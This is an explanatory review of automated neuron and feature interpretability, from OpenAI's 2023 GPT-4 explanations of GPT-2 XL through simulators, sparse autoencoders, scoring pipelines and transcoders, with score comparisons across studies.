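When contractors wrote the explanations, the average score rose only to 0.18, according to the same lecture slides. GPT-4 was just 0.03 below them, so most of its distance from a perfect score must come from the neurons, which may have no short explanation, from a simulator that can't make full use of a good one, or from limits that people share with GPT-4, such as seeing only a few excerpts. For the typical neuron to get a high score, a future explainer would have to be far better than these contractors. They weren't interpretability researchers, though, so a person with more time and better tools might score above 0.18.

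In a partial check from outside OpenAI, Lee and colleagues drew ten neurons at random from each of the 48 layers, had GPT-4 explain them with OpenAI's original prompt, and got an average score of 0.12. Their weaker simulator may account for the difference from OpenAI's 0.15. Chance probably contributed to the drop to 0.23 among neurons that had originally scored above 0.35. With only ten test excerpts per neuron, some scores will be high by luck, and a group chosen for its high scores will include a disproportionate number of these.

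The recorded activations were slightly wrong because OpenAI had run the GPT-2 models with a faster version of the GeLU function than the one GPT-2 was trained with. OpenAI announced this in August 2023 in its code repository, whose description Ecosyste.ms reproduces. For GPT-2 Small, half of the recorded activations were off by 0.009 or less, and one in a thousand by more than about 0.17. Errors of that size are small compared with an activation of about 3, and OpenAI said that the model behaved very similarly with either version, so they are unlikely to explain the low scores.

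### Attempts to raise the scores

The team tried revising explanations, changing the subject model and replacing neurons with something easier to explain.

The team tried to fix the breadth problem by having GPT-4 revise its explanations. GPT-4 wrote sentences to test an explanation, the team ran GPT-2 XL on them to get the real activations, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation based on the results. *用 AI 來解釋 AI* gives the example of a neuron that GPT-4 first described as responding to "all", a word found in every one of its top excerpts. New sentences containing "all" didn't activate the neuron, so GPT-4 corrected the explanation to "not all". Testing new sentences helps because top excerpts alone can't show when a neuron doesn't activate.

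OpenAI changed the subject model by training new models with different activation functions, including a sparse one that leaves neurons at zero more of the time, and reported higher scores for these models. This doesn't help with models that companies have already trained. To benefit, developers would have to build their largest models differently from the start, and they would want to know how much that would reduce performance.

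By far the largest gain came from explaining weighted sums of neurons instead of single neurons. In the earlier illustration with three colours stored in two neurons, neither neuron stood for green, but a weighted sum did (−0.5 times the first plus 0.87 times the second). Researchers call such a weighted sum a direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. If a layer stores its concepts as directions, it has explainable units, but they don't match its individual neurons.

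Leo Gao had the idea of searching for them. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the procedure starts from a random direction and alternates between two steps:

1. GPT-4 explains the direction and simulates its activations, just as it would for a neuron.
2. An optimiser holds the simulated activations fixed and adjusts the direction's weights to bring its real activations closer to them.

Once the simulated activations are fixed, the correlation is a smooth function of the weights, so the second step can use calculus to find which way to adjust each weight. The normal method only fits the explanation to the neuron, while this one also adjusts the direction to fit the explanation.

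In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. That average is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of the neurons that the team explained in the usual way. GPT-4 wrote the explanations in both cases, so its limits as an explainer and the simulator's limits in using the explanations can't be the only reasons the neurons scored low. Much of the problem must come from choosing neurons as the thing to explain.

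The comparison is biased toward the directions, though, because the procedure selects them for being explainable, while the neuron average includes every neuron in the layer. A score of 0.718 shows that layer 10 contains directions that GPT-4 can explain fairly well, but not how many different ones there are or how much of the layer's computation they account for. Sparse autoencoders address this because they are trained to find a large set of directions that together reproduce a layer's activations.

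### Effects of model size

Because the method uses three models, the team could vary the size of each and measure the effect on the scores. The results matter because the forecast depended on explainers improving as subject models grew.

Scores improved with a larger explainer, but Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Lee and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI's prompt and the same simulator on random neurons, and got an average score of 0.096 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer and 0.121 with GPT-4. When they simplified the prompt to show the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, GPT-3.5's average rose to 0.125, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Part of GPT-4's advantage was therefore that it could handle OpenAI's format, which interrupted the text with a number after every token.

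Lee and colleagues also tested both explainers on OpenAI's "neuron puzzles", sets of made-up activations that the OpenAI team designed to have a known correct explanation. The study measured how close in meaning each model's explanation was to the correct one, on a scale where 1 is identical. With OpenAI's prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.856 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.842. This is weak evidence of a small advantage for GPT-4, because there were only 19 puzzles and the measure gives high values even to loosely matching descriptions.

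Larger simulators also predicted activations better, though judging by human evaluation they still fell short of people. The published scores therefore probably understate the quality of the explanations somewhat. If a later test of the forecast uses newer models as both explainer and simulator and the scores are higher, some of the increase may come from better simulation rather than better explanations. A fair comparison between explainers has to use the same simulator.

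Scores also plummeted as the subject model grew, in Atkinson and Feucht's summary, and this third trend runs against the forecast. OpenAI suspected that depth was the reason, since larger models have more layers. The slow gains from better explainers had to offset these steep losses. GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons averaged only 0.15, even though GPT-2 XL was already four years old in 2023 and far smaller. Atkinson and Feucht cite an estimate of about 1.75 trillion parameters for GPT-4, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-2 XL.

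### Limits that OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI acknowledged most of these problems, including that the explanations didn't cover a neuron's effects or mechanism. The Decoder quotes the paper's warning that the missing mechanism "could cause our understanding to generalize incorrectly". The "not all" neuron is a small example, because its explanation fitted every excerpt GPT-4 had seen but was wrong when the text changed.

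OpenAI also described the procedure as "quite compute intensive". Lee and colleagues found that the explanation prompt averaged 2,338 tokens, about four times as long as the text alone. For all 307,200 neurons, that is around 720 million tokens before any simulating or scoring. The total grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so a subject model with a hundred times as many would need about 72 billion tokens for one attempt at each. The simplified prompt reduced the average to 959 tokens and, with GPT-4 as the explainer, scored about the same as the original.

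## Did better explainer models raise the scores for neurons?

Reported scores for neurons are much higher now than in 2023, but more capable explainer models seem to account for little of the rise. Researchers raised scores more by generating many drafts of each explanation and keeping the best, and by training better simulators.

### A simpler prompt

In October 2023, Lee and colleagues tested four alternatives to OpenAI's explanation prompt, which put a number after every token. All four kept the text readable. One added a list of the most strongly activating tokens, one put square brackets around those tokens, one did both, and one did both and gave the tokens' activation values. The table shows the average scores on random GPT-2 XL neurons and the co-authors' ratings out of 5 for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's catalogue.

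| Prompt | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| List | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Brackets | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| List and brackets | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| List, brackets and values | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

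Every new prompt improved GPT-3.5's explanations, according to both the scores and the raters. None made a significant difference to GPT-4's, and with the list prompt the two models tied on random neurons.

On the neurons from above the 0.35 cut-off, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.293 with the list prompt, higher than GPT-4's 0.225. The gap is about ten standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The simulator was also a version of GPT-3.5, so it may have been better at using explanations written in that model's style. The raters, however, slightly preferred GPT-4's explanations.

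The savings were clearer than the gains in quality. With either model, the list prompt lets a researcher explain 2.4 times as many neurons for the same money.

### Many drafts and a trained scorer

A year later the interpretability start-up Transluce focused mainly on choosing among explanations. Its paper *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model from Meta.

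For each neuron, they collected the passages that activated it most, marked the strongly activating tokens, and asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, for many descriptions. They varied the passages and the worked example between requests so that the descriptions would differ. A simulator then scored each description on new text, and they kept the best one.

Drafts for the same neuron can get very different scores. For one neuron in the last layer, five drafts scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The lowest-scoring draft was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", and the highest-scoring was a list of word fragments, including "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

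Scoring this many drafts with a large prompted model, as OpenAI had done, would have been too slow and expensive, so the team trained a simulator, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The simulator learned to take a description and a passage and predict the neuron's real activation on each token, as a whole number from 0 to 10. The team first trained it on randomly chosen drafts for about 2,100 neurons, because they could not yet tell which drafts were good. They then used this simulator to pick the best drafts for another 2,000 neurons and trained a second simulator on those.

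The team also trained the explainer on its own best drafts, a technique called distillation. GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 drafts for each of 2,000 neurons, and the team fine-tuned it to produce the highest-scoring draft directly. Writing more drafts raises the best score, but the benefit falls off quickly. Without this training, the explainer needed about 150 drafts to match the trained version's score with 50. For the full catalogue, the trained explainer wrote 25 drafts per description. Drafting and scoring together cost about $0.046 per neuron.

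Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering lowered the scores. The team thinks this happened because the drafts became less varied. Variety seems to have mattered more than careful reasoning, at least for this small model.

The team's best explainer was a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model whose neurons it was describing, and it did slightly better than the trained GPT-4o-mini. An explainer therefore doesn't have to be larger than the model it explains, at least for describing what triggers a neuron in a model of this size.

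#### Beating a human expert

For comparison with these descriptions, four experts each described several neurons. The expert with the highest scores, a co-author, then described 100 random neurons, using the same passages as the explainer. The co-author could test drafts on the simulator and revise them, and wrote about three drafts per neuron in an average of 3.6 minutes. On fresh text, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, with the automated description scoring higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

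The comparison slightly favored the automated descriptions, because the explainer had 25 drafts to the expert's three and the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions. Choi and colleagues therefore scored both sets again using OpenAI's 2023 simulation method with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model without that training. The average fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's, a smaller gap than before.

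### Why 0.61 and 0.15 are not comparable

The two projects differed in almost everything that affects a score, so a score four times OpenAI's 2023 average of 0.15 does not show that explanations had become four times as good.

| | OpenAI (2023) | Transluce (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Test passages per neuron | 5 top, 5 random | 20 top, 5 random |
| Simulator | GPT-4, prompted | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on real activations |
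| Negative activations | Set to 0 | Described and scored separately |

The simulator alone makes a large difference, as the fall from 0.61 to 0.38 shows. The descriptions were the same both times.

Negative activations matter because a Llama neuron, unlike a GPT-2 neuron, can have large ones. It computes two weighted sums, u and v, and its activation is

a = SiLU(u) × v

where SiLU is a curve much like GPT-2's. If u is 3, SiLU(u) is about 2.86, so the activation is 5.7 when v is 2 and −5.7 when v is −2. The neuron can therefore respond strongly in both directions. Transluce found one whose highest activations came on text about the east, such as beers from the East Coast, and whose lowest came on text about the Pacific Northwest. Each direction got its own description and its own score, and each is an easier target than the whole neuron.

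Even 0.38 isn't comparable with OpenAI's average, because the two scores have only the simulation method in common. Choi and colleagues got averages above OpenAI's even when they gave GPT-4o-mini the activations in OpenAI's original format. They suggest this may be partly because they used a different subject model and different text.

Comparing explainers with people within each project is safer than comparing scores across projects. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 0.03 below contractors. In 2024, Transluce's system scored 0.04 above an expert by the less favourable of its two measures. This is progress, and the expert was harder to beat than the contractors. But OpenAI had predicted that gains would come from more intelligent models, whereas Transluce used a cheap model to generate many explanations and had a good way of choosing between them.

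### Agents that run experiments

OpenAI had already tried having GPT-4 test and revise its explanations, and later systems turned this into a longer investigation.

MAIA, a 2024 system for image models, was an early example. According to Atkinson and Feucht, a user asks what a neuron activates for, and MAIA passes the question to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and gives it tools for generating and editing pictures. GPT-4V proposes images, checks how strongly each one activates the neuron, and uses the results to plan its next experiments. It could, for instance, erase a dog from a photograph to check whether the neuron was responding to the dog or to the grass around it.

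Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, measured how much revising explanations raises their scores for neurons in language models. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of a neuron and breaks them into single conditions, which a clustering program groups into separate meanings. GPT-4o then rewrites the description of each meaning for up to five rounds, using the scores of earlier versions as a guide. The team tested 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers, in three small models. Revision raised the average score by about 0.05 in every tested layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and by 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Scores improved little after about five rounds.

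These gains are relative to the same system without revision, so they don't show how the full system compares with a single explanation from GPT-4o. In each round, GPT-4o writes eight new drafts and the system keeps the best, with up to 40 drafts in total. Part of the gain may come from having more drafts to choose from, as at Transluce.

NeuronScope's separate meanings also overlap. Transluce's method described one Llama neuron as responding to the names of particular US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope split this into three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town or city in the world. The third includes the other two, and it is far too broad if the neuron responds only to some US cities.

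Researchers have used agents built on newer models to study other parts of networks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 that explains the components of a circuit. In each round, the agent analyses the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses and chooses further experiments. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs its agent to propose what a component computes, which tokens it works on and what it contributes downstream. If experiments refute a hypothesis, the agent has to address why it failed. These explanations cover much more than the triggers GPT-4 described in 2023. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses a similar loop to study sparse autoencoder features.

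Researchers seem to have chosen explainer models for neurons more for low cost than for capability. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists four methods for describing neurons in language models. OpenAI's method used GPT-4. The other three used GPT-4o-mini, one of them alongside Gemini 1.5 Pro. NeuronScope used GPT-4o, which, like GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. These studies provide little evidence about what a much more intelligent explainer could do. A direct test would have a 2023 explainer and a 2026 explainer describe the same neurons, then score both sets of explanations with the same simulator.

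### Reading the weights directly

In late 2026, researchers began asking models to interpret networks from their weights, without any text or activations. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights as plain text and name the video game the network had learned to play. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, then got one of their examples to work on his laptop with Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba.

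*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with four game-playing networks. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. Qwen was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 with shuffled weights, so it can extract some information from the weights, but not reliably.

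Newer models have quickly become better at this. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks, while Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a broader test of 42 tasks that also covers repairing and writing weights, reports average scores that rise with model capability, from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.47 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.54 for Opus 5.5. These results support the general idea behind OpenAI's forecast more clearly than any of the neuron scores do.

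The models' ability to read networks is still limited. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, and Astra identified where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. The layout is visible in the first layer's weights, and a person can also see it in a simple heatmap.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found a similar limit when he gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, the model correctly separated the ten outputs into vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Opus 5.5 still found the two groups, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong because it relied on the dataset's usual order. His networks had about 125,000 parameters, and GPT-2 XL has roughly 12,000 times as many.

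The result most relevant to neurons involved a network that Astra had written, weight by weight, to play the game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were non-zero, and its units worked as on/off switches, each with a specific function. For example, two tracked the ball's direction and four predicted where it would land. Goworek and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and Astra independently translate the weights into Python. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. The models had the game's rules and could analyse the weights with code, and the network was tiny. Even so, explanation was easy when each unit had one function, and training rarely produces such units.

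### Explainer, simulator or neuron?

The comparisons since 2023 allow a rough estimate of how much the explainer, the simulator and the neurons each contributed to the low scores.

When researchers held the simulator fixed, a better explainer or a round of revision usually added little. With the list prompt, GPT-4's explanations scored no higher than GPT-3.5's, and revision in NeuronScope added at most about 0.10. An extra 0.10 in 2023 would have closed about an eighth of the 0.85 gap between OpenAI's average and a perfect score. A better explainer could close more of the gap, because the wide spread among Transluce's drafts suggests that GPT-4 missed some good short explanations. An agent built on a 2026 model might also find explanations that nobody has tried.

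The simulator probably lowered the scores more than the explainer did. Replacing the prompted simulator with the trained one closed 37% of the gap in Transluce's scores (0.23 of 0.62). Some of that gain may be spurious, since Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator can learn links between descriptions and activations that mean nothing to a person.

If similar shares applied to GPT-2 XL, the neurons themselves would account for about half of the shortfall. OpenAI's own experiment suggests a higher figure, since replacing single neurons with weighted sums of neurons, with nothing else changed, closed two-thirds of the gap in layer 10. That is probably an overestimate, because the procedure favoured the sums. The neurons' share was therefore probably between half and two-thirds, and a more intelligent explainer can't remove that part of the shortfall while it has to describe each neuron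 in a sentence.

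## Did labelling sparse features instead of neurons solve the problem?

Labelling sparse features instead of neurons only partly solved the problem. In almost every direct comparison, language models explain the features of a sparse autoencoder better than they explain neurons, and switching to features improves explanations much more than using a better explainer does. But many explanations of features are still poor. Results from 2026 also suggest that neurons are easier to interpret than the early comparisons implied, at least at their strongest activations.

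### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of an already trained model. It learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few items from a long list, called the dictionary. Each item, or feature, is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the neurons of a layer. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the features should represent.

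An encoder first works out how strongly each feature is present. For feature i, it multiplies the activations x by a set of weights wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ and sets any negative result to zero:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations. It multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by that feature's activation and adds up the results:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

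Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained their autoencoders to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which is zero when the rebuilt activations match the real ones. The term in brackets penalises the total activation of the features and pushes most of them to zero. The number α sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

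The earlier illustration of superposition, in which two neurons store three colours, shows how this loss can lead to meaningful features. Suppose α is 0.1 and green is present, so the neurons' activations are −0.5 and 0.87. One possible dictionary has a direction for each colour. Another lists the neurons themselves, with separate entries for positive and negative activations because a feature's activation can't be negative.

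| Dictionary | Active entries | Reconstruction error | Total activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, blue | Green at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | Neuron 1 (negative) at 0.5, neuron 2 (positive) at 0.87 | 0 | 1.37 | 0.137 |

Both dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly, but the colour dictionary needs less total activation. The same is true for blue, while the two dictionaries need the same amount for red, which lies along neuron 1. Training on many examples therefore favours the colour dictionary.

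The penalty also makes the autoencoder's feature activations too low. If green's activation is 0.95 instead of 1, for example, the loss falls slightly, to 0.0975. Many later autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest feature activations on each token (often 32 or 64), sets the rest to zero, and minimises only the reconstruction error.

However, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the features are the model's own concepts. When red and green occur together, the colour dictionary needs a total activation of 2 to rebuild the result exactly. With an extra entry for yellow, it could need only 1. If the combination is common, adding that entry lowers the loss, even if the model represents only red and green. Real dictionaries contain many such specific entries. Cunningham and colleagues found three features for apostrophes in different contexts. Bricken,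 Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found over a hundred features in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different setting.

### Why a feature should be easier to describe

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a neuron helps represent many concepts, while a feature's direction can match just one. A feature also fires on fewer tokens, so a short description has less to cover.

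Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic give clear examples from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One feature fires on DNA sequences, which make up only a small fraction of the text that activates the most similar neuron. Another feature fires on Hebrew, but when the team searched for a neuron with Hebrew script among its top examples, they found none. No explainer, however capable, could have discovered from the neurons' top examples alone that this model represents Hebrew.

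### The first comparisons with neurons

Cunningham and colleagues published first, in September 2023, four months after OpenAI's paper. They reused OpenAI's top-and-random scoring but replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

However, they trained most of their autoencoders on the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to, so their main result isn't about neurons. In small open models from the Pythia family, they compared 150 features with 150 directions from each of several other methods, including random directions and the vector's individual coordinates. The features scored highest in the early layers. By layer 4 they did about as well as directions from independent component analysis, an older statistical method, and in the final layer they were barely ahead. Scores also varied widely between features. The first five in the layer 1 dictionary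 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of 0.31.

The team had what it called "mixed success" with the feed-forward layers, where the neurons are. Many features there were more interpretable than neurons, but many others never fired. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half were active enough to explain. The scoring method was the same for features and neurons, but it skipped any that were hardly ever active, so the features' average score leaves out the unused part of the dictionary.

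Anthropic's study, published in October 2023, is a more direct test. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from their 512-neuron layer and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. They compared its features with the layer's neurons in three ways.

One of the authors rated 162 features and neurons by hand without knowing which were which. He scored 412 ranges of their activation, drawn evenly from weak to strong. The team considered features that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

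Claude, Anthropic's language model, then wrote explanations and used them to predict activations on new text, as GPT-4 had done for OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI, the team drew half of the test examples from across the range of activations. Claude's predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

In the remaining test, Claude used the same explanations to guess which next tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude had written the explanations only from text that activated the feature or neuron, so this is some evidence that what activates a feature and what the feature does tend to match.

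These comparisons used the same model, layer, rater and procedure for features and neurons, although the team excluded 460 features that never or almost never fired. The main reason for caution is that the model had only one layer, and Cunningham and colleagues had found that features' advantage over neurons shrank with depth.

### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both trained autoencoders on their commercial models. Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet became known for a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI announced 16 million features for GPT-4 that June, a month after the departures from its Superalignment team. Three of the four people who did that work (Jeff Wu, Leo Gao and Henk Tillman) had also co-written the neuron paper. They had explained GPT-2 XL neuron by neuron a year earlier, but for GPT-4 they used features instead.

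Neither company reported a score comparable to the 0.15 average from 2023. According to a survey by Feldhus and Kopf, Anthropic measured specificity, or how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires. A feature can be very specific and still miss most occurrences of its concept. The survey lists OpenAI's measure as F1, a single score that accounts for both firing without the concept and missing it.

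OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes a simpler check, which was to look at the documents on which a feature fires. One feature fired on phrases about people and things being flawed, such as a remark that a piece of software "has warts". OpenAI acknowledged that many other features had no clear pattern or also fired on unrelated text, and that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. The announcement therefore shows that the method could produce a dictionary for a very large model, but not what share of the entries a person could understand. (How much of GPT-4's behaviour the dictionary captured is a separate question.)

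### EleutherAI's pipeline

Dictionaries of this size made scoring a bottleneck. OpenAI's simulation method already took a lot of compute for 307,200 neurons, and a dictionary could now have fifty times as many entries. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced scoring methods that need less compute, and they released them as open software. The team, mostly from EleutherAI, tested the methods mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B.

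The pipeline works in three steps:

1. It runs the subject model and the autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text and records when each feature fires.
2. It shows an explainer model 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, writes a short description.
3. It gives the description to a judge model and measures how well the judge can use it on new passages.

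In the second step, showing the explainer passages from the whole range of activations worked slightly better on average than showing it only the strongest examples, but not for every feature. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things. With the wider sample, its description also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the wider sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the strongest examples led to a clear one about food and leftovers that scored 0.89.

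#### Five ways to score an explanation

Simulation asks how strongly a feature fires on every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that this precision is mostly wasted, because a feature is inactive on almost all text and what matters most is whether it fires at all. Four of their five methods therefore test whether an explanation separates activating passages from the rest:

- **Detection:** the judge reads whole passages and decides which of them activate the feature.
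- **Fuzzing:** the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.
- **Surprisal:** a language model reads each passage with and without the explanation. A good explanation makes activating passages easier to predict, and helps less with other passages.
- **Embedding:** a small model turns the explanation and the passages into vectors, and the score reflects whether the activating passages lie closest to the explanation.

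Paulo and colleagues estimated what several of these scores cost to compute and compared the scores with people's ratings of how well 81 explanations fitted about 700 passages. The last column gives the rank correlation between each score and those ratings. All the costs except the one for embedding are based on using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
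|---|---|---|
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | not reported |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not reported | 0.34 |

Fuzzing therefore predicts human opinion at least as well as simulation does, at about a fifth of the cost. At these prices, detection scoring for 16 million features would cost about $94,000, and token-by-token simulation would cost about $3 million. Writing the explanations costs even less, about $200 per million.

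The methods sometimes disagree sharply, so the team recommends using more than one. One explanation, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. It described the right kind of word but was too vague about the contexts where that word activates the feature. Another, about web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator couldn't predict which parts of an address activate the feature.

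#### Scoring what a feature does

The fifth method, intervention scoring, tests explanations of a feature's effects instead of its triggers. The explainer sees which next tokens become more likely when the researchers strengthen a feature, and describes the effect. The subject model then continues some new prompts, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A scorer estimates how probable the explanation is given each continuation:

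score = average of [log p(explanation | altered text) − log p(explanation | normal text)]

For example, if the explanation has a probability of 1% after the normal text and 4% after the altered text, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. A strong enough intervention would make any model repeat the same few words, which is easy to describe but uninformative. The team therefore compares features only at a fixed intervention strength, measured by how much the model's output probabilities change.

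In Gemma 2 9B, many features whose triggers were poorly explained had effects that were easy to explain. One such feature makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its triggers are harder to summarise because it fires wherever such a word is likely to come next. Features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Some of the apparent failures of automated interpretability may therefore come from explaining only what triggers a feature. OpenAI's 2023 method could not have detected such effects, so part of the shortfall in its neuron scores may have had the same cause.

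#### Features and neurons under the same judge

Paulo and colleagues also ran neurons through the pipeline. To make the comparison fairer, they counted a neuron as active only when it was among the most active neurons in its layer, which makes neurons sparse too. These are the median scores, where 0.5 is chance:

| Subject model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Features, dictionary of 131,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
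| Gemma 2 9B | Features, dictionary of 16,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons, top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Features, feed-forward dictionary of 262,000 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons, top 32 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Features with random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The explainer and the judge stayed the same throughout, but the dictionaries have far more entries than a layer has neurons. Llama's has about 18 per neuron, so each entry has less to account for. This probably isn't the main reason for the gap, since cutting the Gemma dictionary to an eighth of its size lowered the detection score by only 0.04.

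Explanations of the Llama neurons scored little better than random explanations would. This seems to conflict with the results of Choi and colleagues, whose descriptions of neurons in the same model family predicted activations fairly well. The most likely explanation is the choice of test passages, because Choi and colleagues tested mostly on each neuron's strongest activations, while Paulo and colleagues drew equally from weak, medium and strong ones. Choi and colleagues also described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

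*The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports a similar result for a narrower task, interpreting the units that are active when a model recalls facts. Features of the feed-forward output had interpretability scores of about 0.6, roughly four times the score for neurons.

#### A stronger explainer still adds little

Features also offer a new test of OpenAI's prediction that better models would write better explanations. If neurons were the main obstacle in 2023, removing it might have let stronger explainers pull ahead. Paulo and colleagues had several explainers describe features of Gemma 2 9B and used the same judge for all of them:

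| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Switching the explainer from the 8B to the 70B model helped a little, and switching from the 70B model to Claude made almost no difference. Switching from neurons to features raised the detection score by 0.15 in Gemma and 0.26 in Llama. The team had tuned its prompts for Llama 70B, so Claude might do better with prompts tuned for it, and all of these explainers date from 2024. Still, these results suggest that the choice between neurons and features matters several times more than the choice of explainer.

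A median detection score of 0.74 means that the judge misclassifies about one passage in four for a typical feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same result from running the pipeline on features of Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly on one language, with medians of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. When the judge predicted that a feature would fire, it was right 85% of the time, but it caught only 64% of the cases where the feature did fire. Some explanations also missed an obvious pattern. For example, one feature fires mainly on English, but its explanation lists filler words, idioms and fragments of dialogue without mentioning English.

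### Transcoders

An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, so it can describe what a layer represents without describing what the layer does. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to produce a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Its features therefore approximate the layer's computation.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, also tried a version with a shortcut, the skip transcoder:

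output = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

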